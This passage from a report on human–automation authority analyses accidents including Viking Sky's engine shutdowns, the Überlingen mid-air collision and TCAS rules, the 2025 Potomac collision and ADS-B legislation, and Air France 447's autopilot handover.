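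In August 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was drafting a review of such accidents. The Idaho investigators quoted its count of 63 deaths and 89 injuries from discharges of carbon dioxide fire systems since 1975. The draft of EPA's *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant* warned that regulators and insurers may understand the risk fairly well while maintenance workers do not. The totals show real harm but do not give a rate, and comparing these systems with the alternatives would also require knowing how many there are and how many fires they put out.

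### The submarine Nerpa

The danger is worse at sea, where people who leave the room may not reach fresh air. EPA's *Review of the Use of Carbon Dioxide Total Flooding Fire Extinguishing Systems* describes growing use of these systems, particularly on ships. WorkBoat's *Coast Guard issues safety alert engine room C02 systems* reports a US Coast Guard warning that accidental releases have killed crew members, technicians and inspectors. Coast Guard inspectors were present and at risk in two recent cases.

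On 8 November 2008, a fire system released Freon, another extinguishing gas, aboard the Russian nuclear submarine Nerpa during trials in the Sea of Japan. Twenty people died, 17 of them civilians from the shipyards, according to TASS. RIA Novosti's *Jury Clears Two Men in Nerpa Submarine Disaster Retrial* (2013) reports that 208 people were aboard, almost three times the usual number, because shipyard staff had joined the crew for the trials.

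Suspicion quickly fell on a sailor named Dmitry Grobov. Digges (2008), writing for the environmental group Bellona, reported a source's claim in the newspaper Kommersant that Grobov had entered wrong temperature data for the living quarters, which tripped the system. Digges added that this left many questions raised by survivors' accounts unanswered. Prosecutors eventually accused Grobov of switching the system on by accident and the captain, Dmitry Lavrentyev, of failing to train his crew properly. The Moscow Times' *Sailors Cleared in Nerpa Submarine Disaster* (2013) gives the possible sentences as five years for Grobov and ten for Lavrentyev.

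A jury acquitted both men in September 2011. The military board of Russia's Supreme Court overturned the verdict in May 2012 and ordered a new trial. In April 2013 a second jury unanimously found them not guilty, according to TASS's *Jury finds defendants not guilty of Nerpa submarine accident*, and the prosecution said it would appeal. Two juries therefore refused to put Grobov in a moral crumple zone. Even if the prosecutors were right about what he did, much of the fault would lie with the design, because one sailor's mistake should not be able to fill an occupied compartment with suffocating gas.

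### Viking Sky: engines that stopped in a storm

Automatic systems can also endanger people by taking away something they need, rather than releasing something harmful as in Idaho. On 23 March 2019, automatic systems caused the cruise ship Viking Sky to lose all propulsion in a storm off Hustadvika, a notoriously dangerous stretch of the Norwegian coast, with 915 passengers and 459 crew aboard. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024) estimates that the ship drifted to within a ship's length of running aground.

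Diesel generators supplied the electricity that turned the propellers. A pump drew lubricating oil up through a pipe from a tank under each engine. If the tank is low and the ship rolls, the mouth of the pipe can come out of the oil, so the pump sucks in air and the oil pressure drops. An engine without oil can quickly suffer severe damage. The protection system therefore raised an alarm and reduced the engine's load when the pressure fell, and stopped the engine if the pressure became critically low. A four-second delay prevented shutdowns from brief, harmless dips.

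One of the four generators was already out of service when the ship left its last port. The other three shut down within 15 minutes.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13:37 | Oil pressure drops in one engine; the alarms clear within a minute |
| 13:45 | Two engines shut down. The ship slows, and its stabilisers retract automatically, which makes it roll more |
| 13:56 | The crew restarts one engine |
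| 13:58 | Both running engines shut down, leaving the ship without propulsion or steering |
| 14:00 | The captain sends a Mayday; the crew then drops both anchors, but they do not hold |
| 14:12 | The engineers start pumping oil into the tanks |
| 14:22 | The first generator is back on line |
| 14:37 | Both propeller motors are running, with the ship a length from grounding |

The first helicopter reached the ship at 15:03 and the first tug at about 17:05, and both would have been too late. Helicopters evacuated 460 passengers, about a third of everyone aboard, in roughly 18 hours. The investigators recorded 19 injured passengers, one seriously. Most were hurt when a wave smashed a door into the restaurant where passengers had assembled.

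The tanks held too little oil, and low-level alarms for one engine's tank sounded four times that morning. Each time, an engineer acknowledged the alarm and took no further action. The engineers had learned to distrust the sensors, which were built to measure a column of water up to 15 metres high. The oil was only about half a metre deep, so small errors mattered a great deal. For one tank, the automatic reading that day was 1.9 cubic metres, while a measurement by hand gave 3.0.

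The crew was right that the sensors were inaccurate, but the tanks were low even by the hand measurements. All three held about 3 cubic metres, although the engine manufacturer's guide gave minimum capacities of 4.5 for the smaller engines and 6 for the larger ones. Nobody had told the crew what the correct level was. Over time the crew had also lowered the alarm settings, probably to reduce the number of alarms. The alarm system, which also reported open refrigerator doors and the temperature of the swimming pool, produced about 150 alarms during that morning's second watch and about 1,000 in the ten seconds after the blackout.

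The Norwegian investigators found no deliberate wrongdoing and thought it would be wrong simply to blame the operators. They criticised the ship's managers for giving no instructions on oil levels and said the ship should not have sailed with a generator missing. They also concluded that the tanks were too shallow to meet international rules and that the classification society, Lloyd's Register, had approved them without checking properly. The shipyard disputes this, arguing that a ship of that size would never roll and pitch as far as the rules assume. In its *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident*, the regulator, the Norwegian Maritime Authority, also rejects some of the investigators' conclusions.

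### When should a crew be able to sacrifice the machine?

Each shutdown on Viking Sky was a correct response to a real danger to that engine, but together the shutdowns nearly put the ship and the 1,374 people aboard on the rocks. It might seem that the crew should have had an override to keep the engines running until they wore out.

The investigators made 14 recommendations on matters such as tank design, oil levels and alarms, but did not recommend an override or a looser shutdown limit. For this accident that seems right. The lives on a cruise ship matter far more than an engine, but those lives depended on an engine that still worked. The crew could restart the generators at 14:22 and later because the shutdowns had probably saved them from serious damage. If the crew had kept them running without enough oil, the ship might have gained a few minutes of power and then lost it for good.

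More oil in the tanks would have been a better remedy. The investigators' simulations suggest that the pipe would have stayed under about 20 centimetres of oil if the tanks had been filled to the manufacturer's highest recommended level. The cargo ship El Faro, whose crew had probably not topped up the oil either, lost propulsion in much the same way during a hurricane in 2015. A list probably exposed the oil pipe, and the ship sank with all 33 people aboard.

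Overriding an engine's automatic shutdown becomes easier to justify as a ship gets closer to the rocks. At 13:58 Viking Sky needed hours of power, so running an engine until it was destroyed would have been a poor choice. If an engine had been running at 14:36 and about to shut down, even five more minutes of thrust might have been worth losing it. Someone on the bridge can see the shore, but the protection system measures only the engine. This supports Inagaki's argument that whether a human or the automation should decide can change from one moment to the next.

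An override makes most sense when stopping the machine would put people in immediate danger, the machine will probably run long enough to get them out of it, and the damage from running it will not itself hurt anyone. An overheated bearing may only ruin an engine, but it can also start a fire. If another engine can take over at once, there is little reason to keep the failing one running.

Nobody can weigh all this in four seconds, least of all with 1,000 alarms sounding, so the decision has to come earlier. Some warships have a "battle short", a switch the crew sets before combat so that protective devices do not cut power to vital equipment. Designers of fire pumps commonly make the choice permanent by letting the motor burn out rather than stop while it is supplying water to a fire.

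A ship's designer could also treat the last running engine differently from the others. Viking Sky's protection systems applied the same limit to every engine, although losing the last one in a storm is far more dangerous than losing one of three. For the last engine, the system could cut the load further, warn the bridge, and wait longer before stopping it. Waiting longer would raise the chance of wrecking the only engine left, and the right delay would depend on how long that engine can run without oil before it fails, which the manufacturer would have to test.

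Sometimes it is enough to make the shutdown easy to undo. After the blackout, the engineers could not restart the generators remotely until they reset the alarm at the engine and again in the control room, and some attempts failed because they did the steps in the wrong order. They handled the propeller motors better. In the heavy seas the propellers kept coming out of the water and spinning too fast, which could trip the motors' overspeed protection. The chief engineer controlled the motors by hand to prevent this, and an electrician stood by to reset the protection whenever it tripped, so the protection stayed in place and the ship lost little thrust.

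## Überlingen and collision avoidance: a controller and a machine give opposite orders

A controller on the ground keeps airliners apart by radar and radio. If that fails, a device on board warns the pilots and tells them whether to climb or descend. On 1 July 2002, near the German town of Überlingen on Lake Constance, one crew received opposite orders from the controller and the device within seconds, and 71 people died in the collision that followed.

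The device is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It handles three of the four steps in a decision (sensing, diagnosing and choosing) and leaves the fourth, acting, to the pilots.

### How TCAS works

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that replies automatically when another radio interrogates it. TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay before the reply and finds its bearing with a directional antenna. The reply contains the aircraft's altitude. TCAS works independently of the ground and covers up to about 40 nautical miles ahead, according to the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account of Überlingen.

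TCAS estimates the time left until two aircraft are closest, because aircraft can fly side by side without risk. This time is roughly the distance between them divided by their closing speed, and TCAS recalculates it every second. At cruising height it gives a warning at 48 seconds and an order at 35, if it also predicts too small a vertical gap. At Überlingen the aircraft were 9.94 nautical miles apart at the warning and 7.11 miles apart 14 seconds later. They were closing at about 0.2 miles a second, so at 7.11 miles they were about 35 seconds from their closest point.

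The TCAS warning is a *traffic advisory*, a synthetic voice calling "traffic, traffic". Pilots should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre. The order is a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb, climb", with a green arc on the vertical speed dial showing the required rate. Pilots should start within five seconds and climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. If the gap is not opening quickly enough, TCAS calls for 2,500 feet a minute.

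When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one advises a climb and the other a descent. TCAS never orders a turn. If one crew ignores its advisory and stays level, the other can still open a gap, but if that crew does the opposite of its advisory, both aircraft move the same way and the gap may not open.

### One controller at Zurich

The Swiss company Skyguide controlled this part of southern German airspace from Zurich. Two controllers were on duty that night. About 20 minutes before the collision, one of them went to rest in a lounge beyond calling distance, a practice that Skyguide's management had tolerated for years. The other then worked as planner, radar controller and supervisor. His assistant was not qualified to control traffic.

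The remaining controller was working at two screens with different radio frequencies and had to move between them to speak to different aircraft. He also had to guide a delayed Airbus into Friedrichshafen. Neither he nor his colleague had known it was coming when his colleague left.

Controllers in the neighbouring centre at Karlsruhe saw the danger first. Their computer raised a conflict alert two minutes before the collision, and they tried eleven times to telephone Zurich, getting first a busy signal and then a ringing tone. They did not broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency because the rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach. The BFU could not establish whether either crew was listening to that frequency.

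### The last fifty seconds

A Russian Tupolev 154 of Bashkirian Airlines was carrying nine crew and 60 passengers, most of them children, from Moscow to Barcelona. A DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths.

| Seconds before impact | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
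| 43 | Controller starts an order to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | Flying level |
| 36 | The pilot pushes the nose down. In the same second, TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent |
| 34 | Descending | The pilot switches off the autopilot and descends |
| 33 | The copilot points out that TCAS is ordering a climb; the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down | Descending |
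| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend; the instructor acknowledges it | Descending |
| 22 | Descending at about 1,900 feet a minute | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | Descending | The crew radios "TCAS descent"; the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb; the copilot points this out | Descending |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The copilot who twice pointed out the advisory had no official function on that flight and was sitting behind the others. The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the controls, and the descent stopped steepening. After the controller repeated his order, the pilot pushed forward again.

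The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was on their left, as the TCAS display showed. An alarm sounded in the Zurich control room 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody heard it.

Each aircraft descended about 1,100 feet before they collided. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it, so without TCAS the controller's order, though late, would probably have prevented the collision. The TCAS advisories would also have prevented it if both crews had followed them.

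### The rules in 2002

The BFU named two immediate causes. Air traffic control in Zurich noticed the conflict too late to guarantee the required separation, and the Tupolev crew descended against the TCAS advisory. It also named Skyguide's night staffing and incomplete, partly contradictory rules on TCAS as underlying causes.

The operating procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, described TCAS advisories as assistance and left pilots "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict. An attachment to another ICAO document warned that pilots must not manoeuvre opposite to an advisory. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, but a later chapter told pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with their clearance. The Tupolev's manual described looking out of the window and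 correctly carrying out all controllers' instructions as the most important protection, with TCAS as an additional aid.

Some guidance was clear. A 1998 leaflet from Europe's joint aviation authorities told pilots who received conflicting orders to follow the TCAS advisory. Germany's published flight information told pilots never to manoeuvre in the direction opposite to an advisory, because TCAS might have coordinated with another aircraft without their knowledge.

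The Tupolev crew had reasons to trust the controller, who could see all the traffic and sounded certain. His order also came first, so the crew was already descending when TCAS ordered a climb. But he did not know what advisories TCAS was giving either crew. The equipment could send them to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated that link. A controller was supposed to stop giving contrary instructions once a pilot reported an advisory, but the Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it, and the Tupolev's crew never did.

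According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Skyguide accepted the investigators' finding that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly.

### Why TCAS did not reverse its orders

Both aircraft carried TCAS version 7.0, which could reverse an advisory if one crew did the opposite. At Überlingen it could have told the Tupolev to keep descending and the Boeing to climb. It did not, because it could reverse an advisory only when the aircraft were at least 100 feet apart in height, a condition the designers had included partly to prevent repeated reversals. The two aircraft descended almost level with each other, and their altitudes, recorded in 128-foot steps, never differed by more than one step.

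Engineers had begun studying an improvement in 2000. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a refined form of it in April 2009 as version 7.1, which drops the 100-foot condition. Spain's Supreme Court, in the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 649/2014* (2015), took the long delay as a sign of how complicated such a change is. Units from several manufacturers have to work together, and a fix for one kind of encounter can cause problems in another.

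### How the courts spread the responsibility

Five rulings in three countries reached different answers, partly because each court was dealing with different defendants.

| Court | Whom it held responsible | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Constance, Germany, July 2006 | The German state | Germany had never validly transferred control of its airspace to Switzerland |
| Bülach, Switzerland, September 2007 | Three Skyguide managers and the head of the maintenance work | They left known safety gaps open, above all a single controller at night |
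| Barcelona, first instance, March 2010 | Honeywell and ACSS, the makers of TCAS, for a 20 per cent share of the fault | Their pilot's guide did not make clear that the advisory came first |
| Barcelona, appeal, May 2012 | Honeywell and ACSS, fully | TCAS should have reversed its orders and did not |
| Spanish Supreme Court, January 2015 | Honeywell and ACSS, jointly with the Zurich control centre | Either could have prevented the collision |

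Bashkirian Airlines sued Germany for 2.6 million euros in the court in Constance. The chief judge thought that the crash could have been avoided if a warning program and the telephone at Zurich had been working, according to DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006). Both were under repair that night.

The court in Bülach gave the three managers one-year suspended sentences for negligent manslaughter. DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) reported the judge as saying that having one controller run the whole centre at night went "completely against air traffic security principles". The fourth man received a lighter penalty, but accounts of it differ. DW reported a fine and 90 days in jail, while *The Überlingen Case* (2012), by Starrantino and Finocchiaro, safety specialists at the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, describes a suspended financial penalty. The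 court acquitted four other employees.

Starrantino and Finocchiaro see the verdict as part of a shift from punishing the person nearest the accident towards punishing those who run the organisation. The Swiss court did not make the controller a moral crumple zone, but he did not live to see the verdict. In February 2004 a Russian man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision, and who blamed the controller for it, stabbed him to death.

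The Spanish case began in the United States, where relatives of 30 of the dead sued the two American manufacturers, and the American courts sent it to Spain. The first judge rejected the claim that the reversal logic was defective. He or she divided the fault between Skyguide (60 per cent), the Russian pilot (20 per cent) and the manufacturers (20 per cent), and awarded about $10.5 million. The appeal court raised this to about $66.5 million. It reasoned that TCAS was the last barrier and that a reversal would undoubtedly have prevented the collision, so others' earlier mistakes no longer counted.

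The Tribunal Supremo removed the finding that the design was defective, because the makers could legally sell only the version that the FAA had approved. It kept the findings of manufacturing and information defects. It also judged that the failures at Zurich were about as serious as the makers', and halved the damages that ACSS owed under Arizona law. Honeywell got no reduction, because under New Jersey law a defendant cannot share blame with somebody the plaintiffs have not sued.

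The appeal court had also cleared the Russian crew, disagreeing with the first judge and the German investigators, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision. The appeal judges adopted the Swiss criminal judges' reasoning that the controller's orders had sounded competent and that his mention of traffic at two o'clock could have suggested a third aircraft that TCAS was not showing. That seems fair to the crew, given how the manuals were worded.

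The Supreme Court's division of fault is also more convincing than the appeal court's. If a court puts all the blame on the last barrier, whoever runs the earlier ones has less reason to maintain them.

### The advisory now outranks the controller

According to Airbus' *Safety Innovation #11*, ICAO and national authorities decided after Überlingen that TCAS advisories take precedence over a controller's instructions. A pilot who receives both must follow the advisory and never manoeuvre against it.

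Controllers are better than TCAS at most of the work of keeping aircraft apart, because they plan minutes ahead and can turn aircraft as well as change their altitude. But in the last 35 seconds before a possible collision, TCAS has more recent measurements and has already coordinated with the other aircraft. A correct order from a controller who does not know about the advisories can then be fatal. This illustrates Inagaki's argument that whether the human or the machine has authority should depend on the moment.

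The rule gives the machine's advisory priority over the controller's instruction, but the pilot can still refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, for instance by making it stall. The FAA's guidance in 2001 already allowed this, and also let crews decline an advisory if they could clearly see the other aircraft and were sure of missing it.

Crews that always obey TCAS advisories will sometimes manoeuvre unnecessarily. TCAS can issue an advisory when an aircraft climbs fast towards a level 1,000 feet below another, even though its crew intends to stop there. If the crew follows the advisory, the aircraft loses a few hundred feet of height and the controller has some extra work. The expected-value test still favours obeying, because an unnecessary manoeuvre at cruising height does little harm and a missed one can kill everybody on two aircraft. A crew that stops to judge whether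 the advisory is genuine also uses up the seconds it has to act.

### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

Normally a pilot has to switch off the autopilot and fly the advisory by hand. The Boeing's crew at Überlingen did this within about two seconds, but the aircraft took another 12 seconds to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute. Some other crews pull too hard or go the wrong way. Airbus therefore connected TCAS to the autopilot, which flies the climb or descent while the crew monitors it and tells the controller.

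Coupling the collision-avoidance system to the autopilot turns a human-in-the-loop protection into supervised automation, in which pilots can still disconnect the autopilot and fly manually. Some fighters go further, with a ground-avoidance system that acts without the pilot's approval. Airbus gives no figures for how often crews followed advisories before and after the change, so it is unclear how much the coupling helps.

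Coupling the autopilot to the collision-avoidance system might not have saved the Tupolev. In the same second that the advisory came, the pilot switched off the autopilot's control of height to obey the controller. Coupling makes the manoeuvre quicker and more accurate for crews who mean to follow the advisory, but they must first know that it takes priority over the controller's order.

### ACAS X: working out the answer in advance

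Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand, including its fixed time thresholds and the 100-foot condition. A newer family of systems, ACAS X, gets its decisions from a calculation that computers do before installation. ACAS Xa is for airliners and ACAS Xr is for helicopters.

The designers first put a cost on everything they want to avoid. A collision costs an enormous amount, an advisory costs a little because it disturbs the flight, and a reversal costs somewhat more. They also build a statistical model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, including pilots who respond late. A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach, using this formula:

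J(s, t) = the lowest value, over all a, of C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · J(s′, t − 1)

Here s is the situation (the vertical gap, how fast each aircraft is climbing or descending, and the advisory already in force), and t is the number of seconds left. The letter a stands for each possible action, including silence. C is the immediate cost of that action, P is the chance that it leads to a new situation s′ one second later, and J is the lowest expected cost from there on. At t = 0, J depends only on whether the aircraft have collided. The computer starts from that value and works out J for one second earlier, then two seconds, and so on. The results are stored in a large table, where the unit on board looks up the action with the lowest expected cost every second.

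Suppose, with invented figures, that a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an advisory a penalty of 10. Ordering a climb now leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision, so its expected penalty is 10 + 1 = 11. Waiting one more second leaves a 1 in 500 chance, for an expected penalty of 20 (ignoring any later advisory), so the system orders the climb. If waiting left only a 1 in 2,000 chance, its expected penalty would be 5, and the system would not issue an advisory.

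This is the expected-value test from the start of the report, applied to each situation separately instead of once to the whole system. It has the same weakness, because people choose the penalties and the model may not match how pilots fly. Nobody can check such a table by reading it, least of all a crew in five seconds, so engineers have to test it on very large numbers of simulated encounters.

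### Washington, January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. The jet's TCAS worked as designed, but its altitude limits stopped it from issuing a resolution advisory, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

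TCAS measures height above the ground by radio and stops giving resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, where an order to descend could fly an aircraft into the ground. An abrupt climb is also riskier for a slow aircraft about to land, and aircraft near an airport often pass close to each other safely. The designers accepted that TCAS would fail to warn of more real conflicts near the ground in exchange for fewer unnecessary manoeuvres.

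That trade-off depends on real conflicts at low height being rare. The limit was sensible at most airports, but it left this one badly protected because such conflicts were not rare enough there. Helicopters could fly directly beneath the path of landing airliners, and the NTSB found that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters but did not analyse the data properly or act in time.

The investigators simulated what a system using ADS-B In would have done. Aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcast their satellite-derived position, and ADS-B In receives those broadcasts and displays the traffic. The NTSB (2026) published the wording of the simulated alerts for the jet, and its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), gives the timing of the other simulated alerts.

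| Seconds before impact | Simulated warning with ADS-B In | What actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Jet: "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" | No alert |
| 48 | Helicopter: text alert on a tablet app | No alert |
| 35 | Jet: "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, two miles" | No alert |
| 26 | | Conflict alert on the controller's radar display |
| About 20 | | Jet: "traffic, traffic" from TCAS |
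| 19 | | Controller asks whether the helicopter has the jet in sight |

The simulated alerts are only warnings, so a person would still have had to find the other aircraft and decide what to do. But the alerts would have come three times as early as the real one in the jet and shown the crew where to look, which matters a great deal at night against the lights of a city.

The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026) reports that the helicopter was flying with ADS-B Out switched off for security reasons, although it was on a training flight. An ADS-B In receiver can often still display such an aircraft, because US ground stations relay radar positions of aircraft that are not broadcasting.

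The board made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. It called for ADS-B In, with audible alerts, on military aircraft and on every aircraft that must have ADS-B Out. It also recommended that spoken traffic advisories include the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative height. Airliners would switch from TCAS to ACAS X, and helicopters in the busiest airspace would carry ACAS Xr once the standard exists.

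Fitting ACAS X would not by itself remove the gap near the ground, because ACAS Xa also has altitude limits. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study whether it can safely lower those limits and, if so, to require the change on existing aircraft. This caution is reasonable because lower limits would bring back some of the false actions the designers wanted to prevent.

### The bills in Congress

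The NTSB had recommended ADS-B In since 2008, but the FAA had not required it, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026), so the debate moved to Congress. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require widespread use of ADS-B In. In February 2026 the Pentagon withdrew its support, citing cost and operational security, and the bill failed in the House of Representatives. The vote was 264 to 133 in favor, one vote short of the two-thirds majority required by the fast-track procedure the House was using, according to FOX 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?*

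The House wrote its own bill, the ALERT Act. The NTSB objected to the first version because it required only equipment "capable" of receiving ADS-B, and only on some aircraft in some airspace. After the House committee changed the text, the board said the bill addressed the recommendations. AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act* reports that the revised bill set a deadline of 31 December 2031 for certain aircraft and let operators comply with portable receivers, but that the airline pilots' union wanted a full system for commercial aircraft.

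The House passed the bill, which exempts fighters, bombers and drones, by 396 votes to 10 in April 2026. The victims' families said that some of the technology the bill relied on was not ready for sale and that operators would ask for waivers, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*.

On 17 November 2026, leaders of the House and Senate transport committees announced an agreement in principle that aircraft with ADS-B Out must also have ADS-B In. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reports that they had not settled the rules for military aircraft, such as the helicopter in this collision. Senator Ted Cruz expected Congress to pass the law before its term ends in early January. Daleo (2026), in *Congress' ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says*, reports that Senator Jerry Moran thought the debate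 could run into 2027, in which case lawmakers would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress.

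## Air France 447: automation hands control back when its sensors fail

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice probably blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the aircraft themselves, whereas at Überlingen an automatic system had given the pilots instructions. Flight 447 hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

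The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's accident investigators. It draws on flight recorders that searchers raised from a depth of 3,900 metres, 23 months after the crash.

### What the A330 does for its pilots

A wing lifts an aircraft by meeting the air at a slight upward angle, the *angle of attack*. Lift increases with that angle up to a limit, beyond which it decreases and the wing *stalls*. A stalled aircraft drops even at full engine power, and the pilot has to push the nose down to recover.

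A330 pilots steer with small side-sticks, and computers use the stick movements to move the control surfaces. Under the usual rules, which Airbus calls *normal law*, the computers also limit the nose and bank angles, the speed, the load on the structure and the angle of attack. The aircraft will not stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back.

The aircraft calculates an airspeed from each of three *Pitot probes*, small forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. The flight control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. If one speed drifts away from the others, the computers drop it and average the remaining two. If those two also disagree, or the speed in use falls by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers switch to a reduced mode called *alternate law*.

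In this form of alternate law, the stick controls climb and descent much as before, but it moves the roll surfaces directly, so the aircraft responds differently in roll. The limit on structural load remains, but the limit on angle of attack disappears, leaving only a stall warning in which a synthetic voice calls "stall, stall". The autopilot and the automatic thrust control usually disconnect as well.

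Disconnecting the autopilot when its data are doubtful is reasonable, because an autopilot that follows a false speed can fly the aircraft into danger. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a control function later acted on one false reading. But on the A330, disconnecting on doubtful data meant that the pilots lost the autopilot and the stall protection in the same second.

### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The captain had left to rest about eight minutes earlier. The copilot flying the plane, in the right seat, had 2,936 flying hours, and the copilot monitoring him had 6,547. The captain had not clearly named a deputy or left instructions for crossing the storm zone ahead.

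| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Switches to alternate law and rolls to the right | The pilot flying takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 5 | Two very short stall warnings, about three seconds apart | The monitoring pilot asks, "What is that?" |
| 11 | Climbing | The monitoring pilot says, "We've lost the speeds" |
| 21 | Climbing at about 6,000 feet a minute | The monitoring pilot soon notices the climb and asks several times for a descent |
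| 46 | Continuous stall warning at about 37,500 feet | The pilot flying sets full thrust and pulls the nose up again |
| 92 | Falling, after a peak of about 38,000 feet | The monitoring pilot takes over without warning, and the pilot flying takes control back almost at once |
| 97 | Falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | The captain returns; seconds later the stall warning stops |
| About 130 | The stall warning starts again | The pilot flying pushes the nose down |
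| 252 | Ground-proximity warnings: "sink rate", "pull up" | Both pilots have been moving their sticks |
| 263 | Hits the sea with its nose 16 degrees up | |

The left-hand display showed a wrong speed for only 29 seconds, and the right-hand one for 61 seconds at most. When the BEA simulated the first 50 seconds without any stick movement, the aircraft rolled gradually, but its height and nose angle hardly changed.

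The pilot may have pulled up to regain height he had not lost, because the blocked probes also made the altitude reading drop by about 330 feet. Before the failure, he had wanted to climb out of the cloud. Surprise and unfamiliar controls may explain why his first movements were so violent, but the BEA could not establish why he kept pulling. The climb slowed the aircraft, and by the time the continuous warning began, only a firm push forward would have helped.

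The *flight director* may have misled the pilot. It draws two crossbars on the main display, and a pilot who keeps the aircraft symbol on them follows the path the computers have calculated. The bars vanished when the speeds became invalid. Whenever two speeds agreed again, the bars came back without any action from the crew, but in a different mode. At 21 seconds they indicated a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, roughly what the aircraft was already doing. Four seconds before the continuous stall warning they reappeared, indicating a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, and stayed for most of the next minute.

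The BEA reconstructed the positions of the flight director bars by calculation, because the recorders had not stored them. It thinks the pilot probably tried to follow the bars. The airline's procedure for unreliable speeds tells pilots to switch the flight director off, but neither copilot did.

### A warning that stopped when it was most needed

The stall warning depends on vanes that measure the angle of attack, and the vanes need enough airflow to work. The designers therefore made the computers ignore the vanes whenever all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, partly to prevent false warnings. They had not allowed for a stall so deep that the measured speeds would fall that low.

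Flight 447's stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured speeds became invalid. The angle of attack was by then above 40 degrees. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning began again. It restarted ten times before the crash. On at least two occasions he seems to have responded by pulling back, which was the wrong action but silenced the warning.

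This probably did not decide the outcome, because by then only a very determined crew that understood the stall might have recovered. But it made things harder for the captain, who returned to the cockpit to find a falling aircraft, an intermittent warning and two colleagues who told him they had tried everything.

The pilot flying may also have thought the aircraft was going too fast. At one point he said so and pulled the thrust back to idle. An A330 shakes when it stalls, and pilots had learned that shaking could mean either a stall or excessive speed, although an A330 shakes only near a stall. The cockpit message screen showed a maximum speed but no minimum.

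### What the crew needed at the handover

A crew taking over has to know what has failed. The A330's computers had detected a sudden drop in the measured speeds, but no message gave that as the cause. The screen listed the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and the list kept changing. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. During those 46 seconds, the crew had to steady the aircraft, work out the fault and find the right procedure.

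Pilots who doubted their airspeed readings had a simple procedure to follow. They were to turn off the automatic systems, then set a nose angle and thrust that they knew would keep the aircraft safe. Both copilots noticed that the airspeed readings had been lost, but neither asked for the procedure.

Neither pilot had practised handling unreliable speeds in cruise. Their one simulator session on the fault, a few months before, took place at low altitude and without the mass of messages they met that night. Their stall exercises were at about 10,000 feet, and they knew the warning was coming. In cruise, an increase of only about 1.5 degrees in angle of attack can set off the stall warning, so movements that are harmless lower down can trigger it.

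According to Airbus's training manual, the aircraft's protections made training in recovery from unusual attitudes unnecessary. A fault could remove those protections and leave the pilots without the skill to recover, which is a clear example of Bainbridge's irony.

### How other crews coped

The BEA compared flight 447 with 13 earlier cases in which A330s or closely related A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and the stall warning sounded in nine cases. Neither the recorded data nor the crews' accounts showed anyone carrying out the unreliable-speed procedure, and four crews did not identify the problem. All 13 crews still kept control of their aircraft. Apart from a few deliberate descents, altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, because most crews kept the nose at roughly the same angle.

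The comparison shows that an ordinary crew could survive this failure, but also that the procedure the safety case relied on did not work as intended, since nobody used it. Airbus assumed that crews were trained in the procedure when it classed the loss of airspeed readings as "major" rather than something worse.

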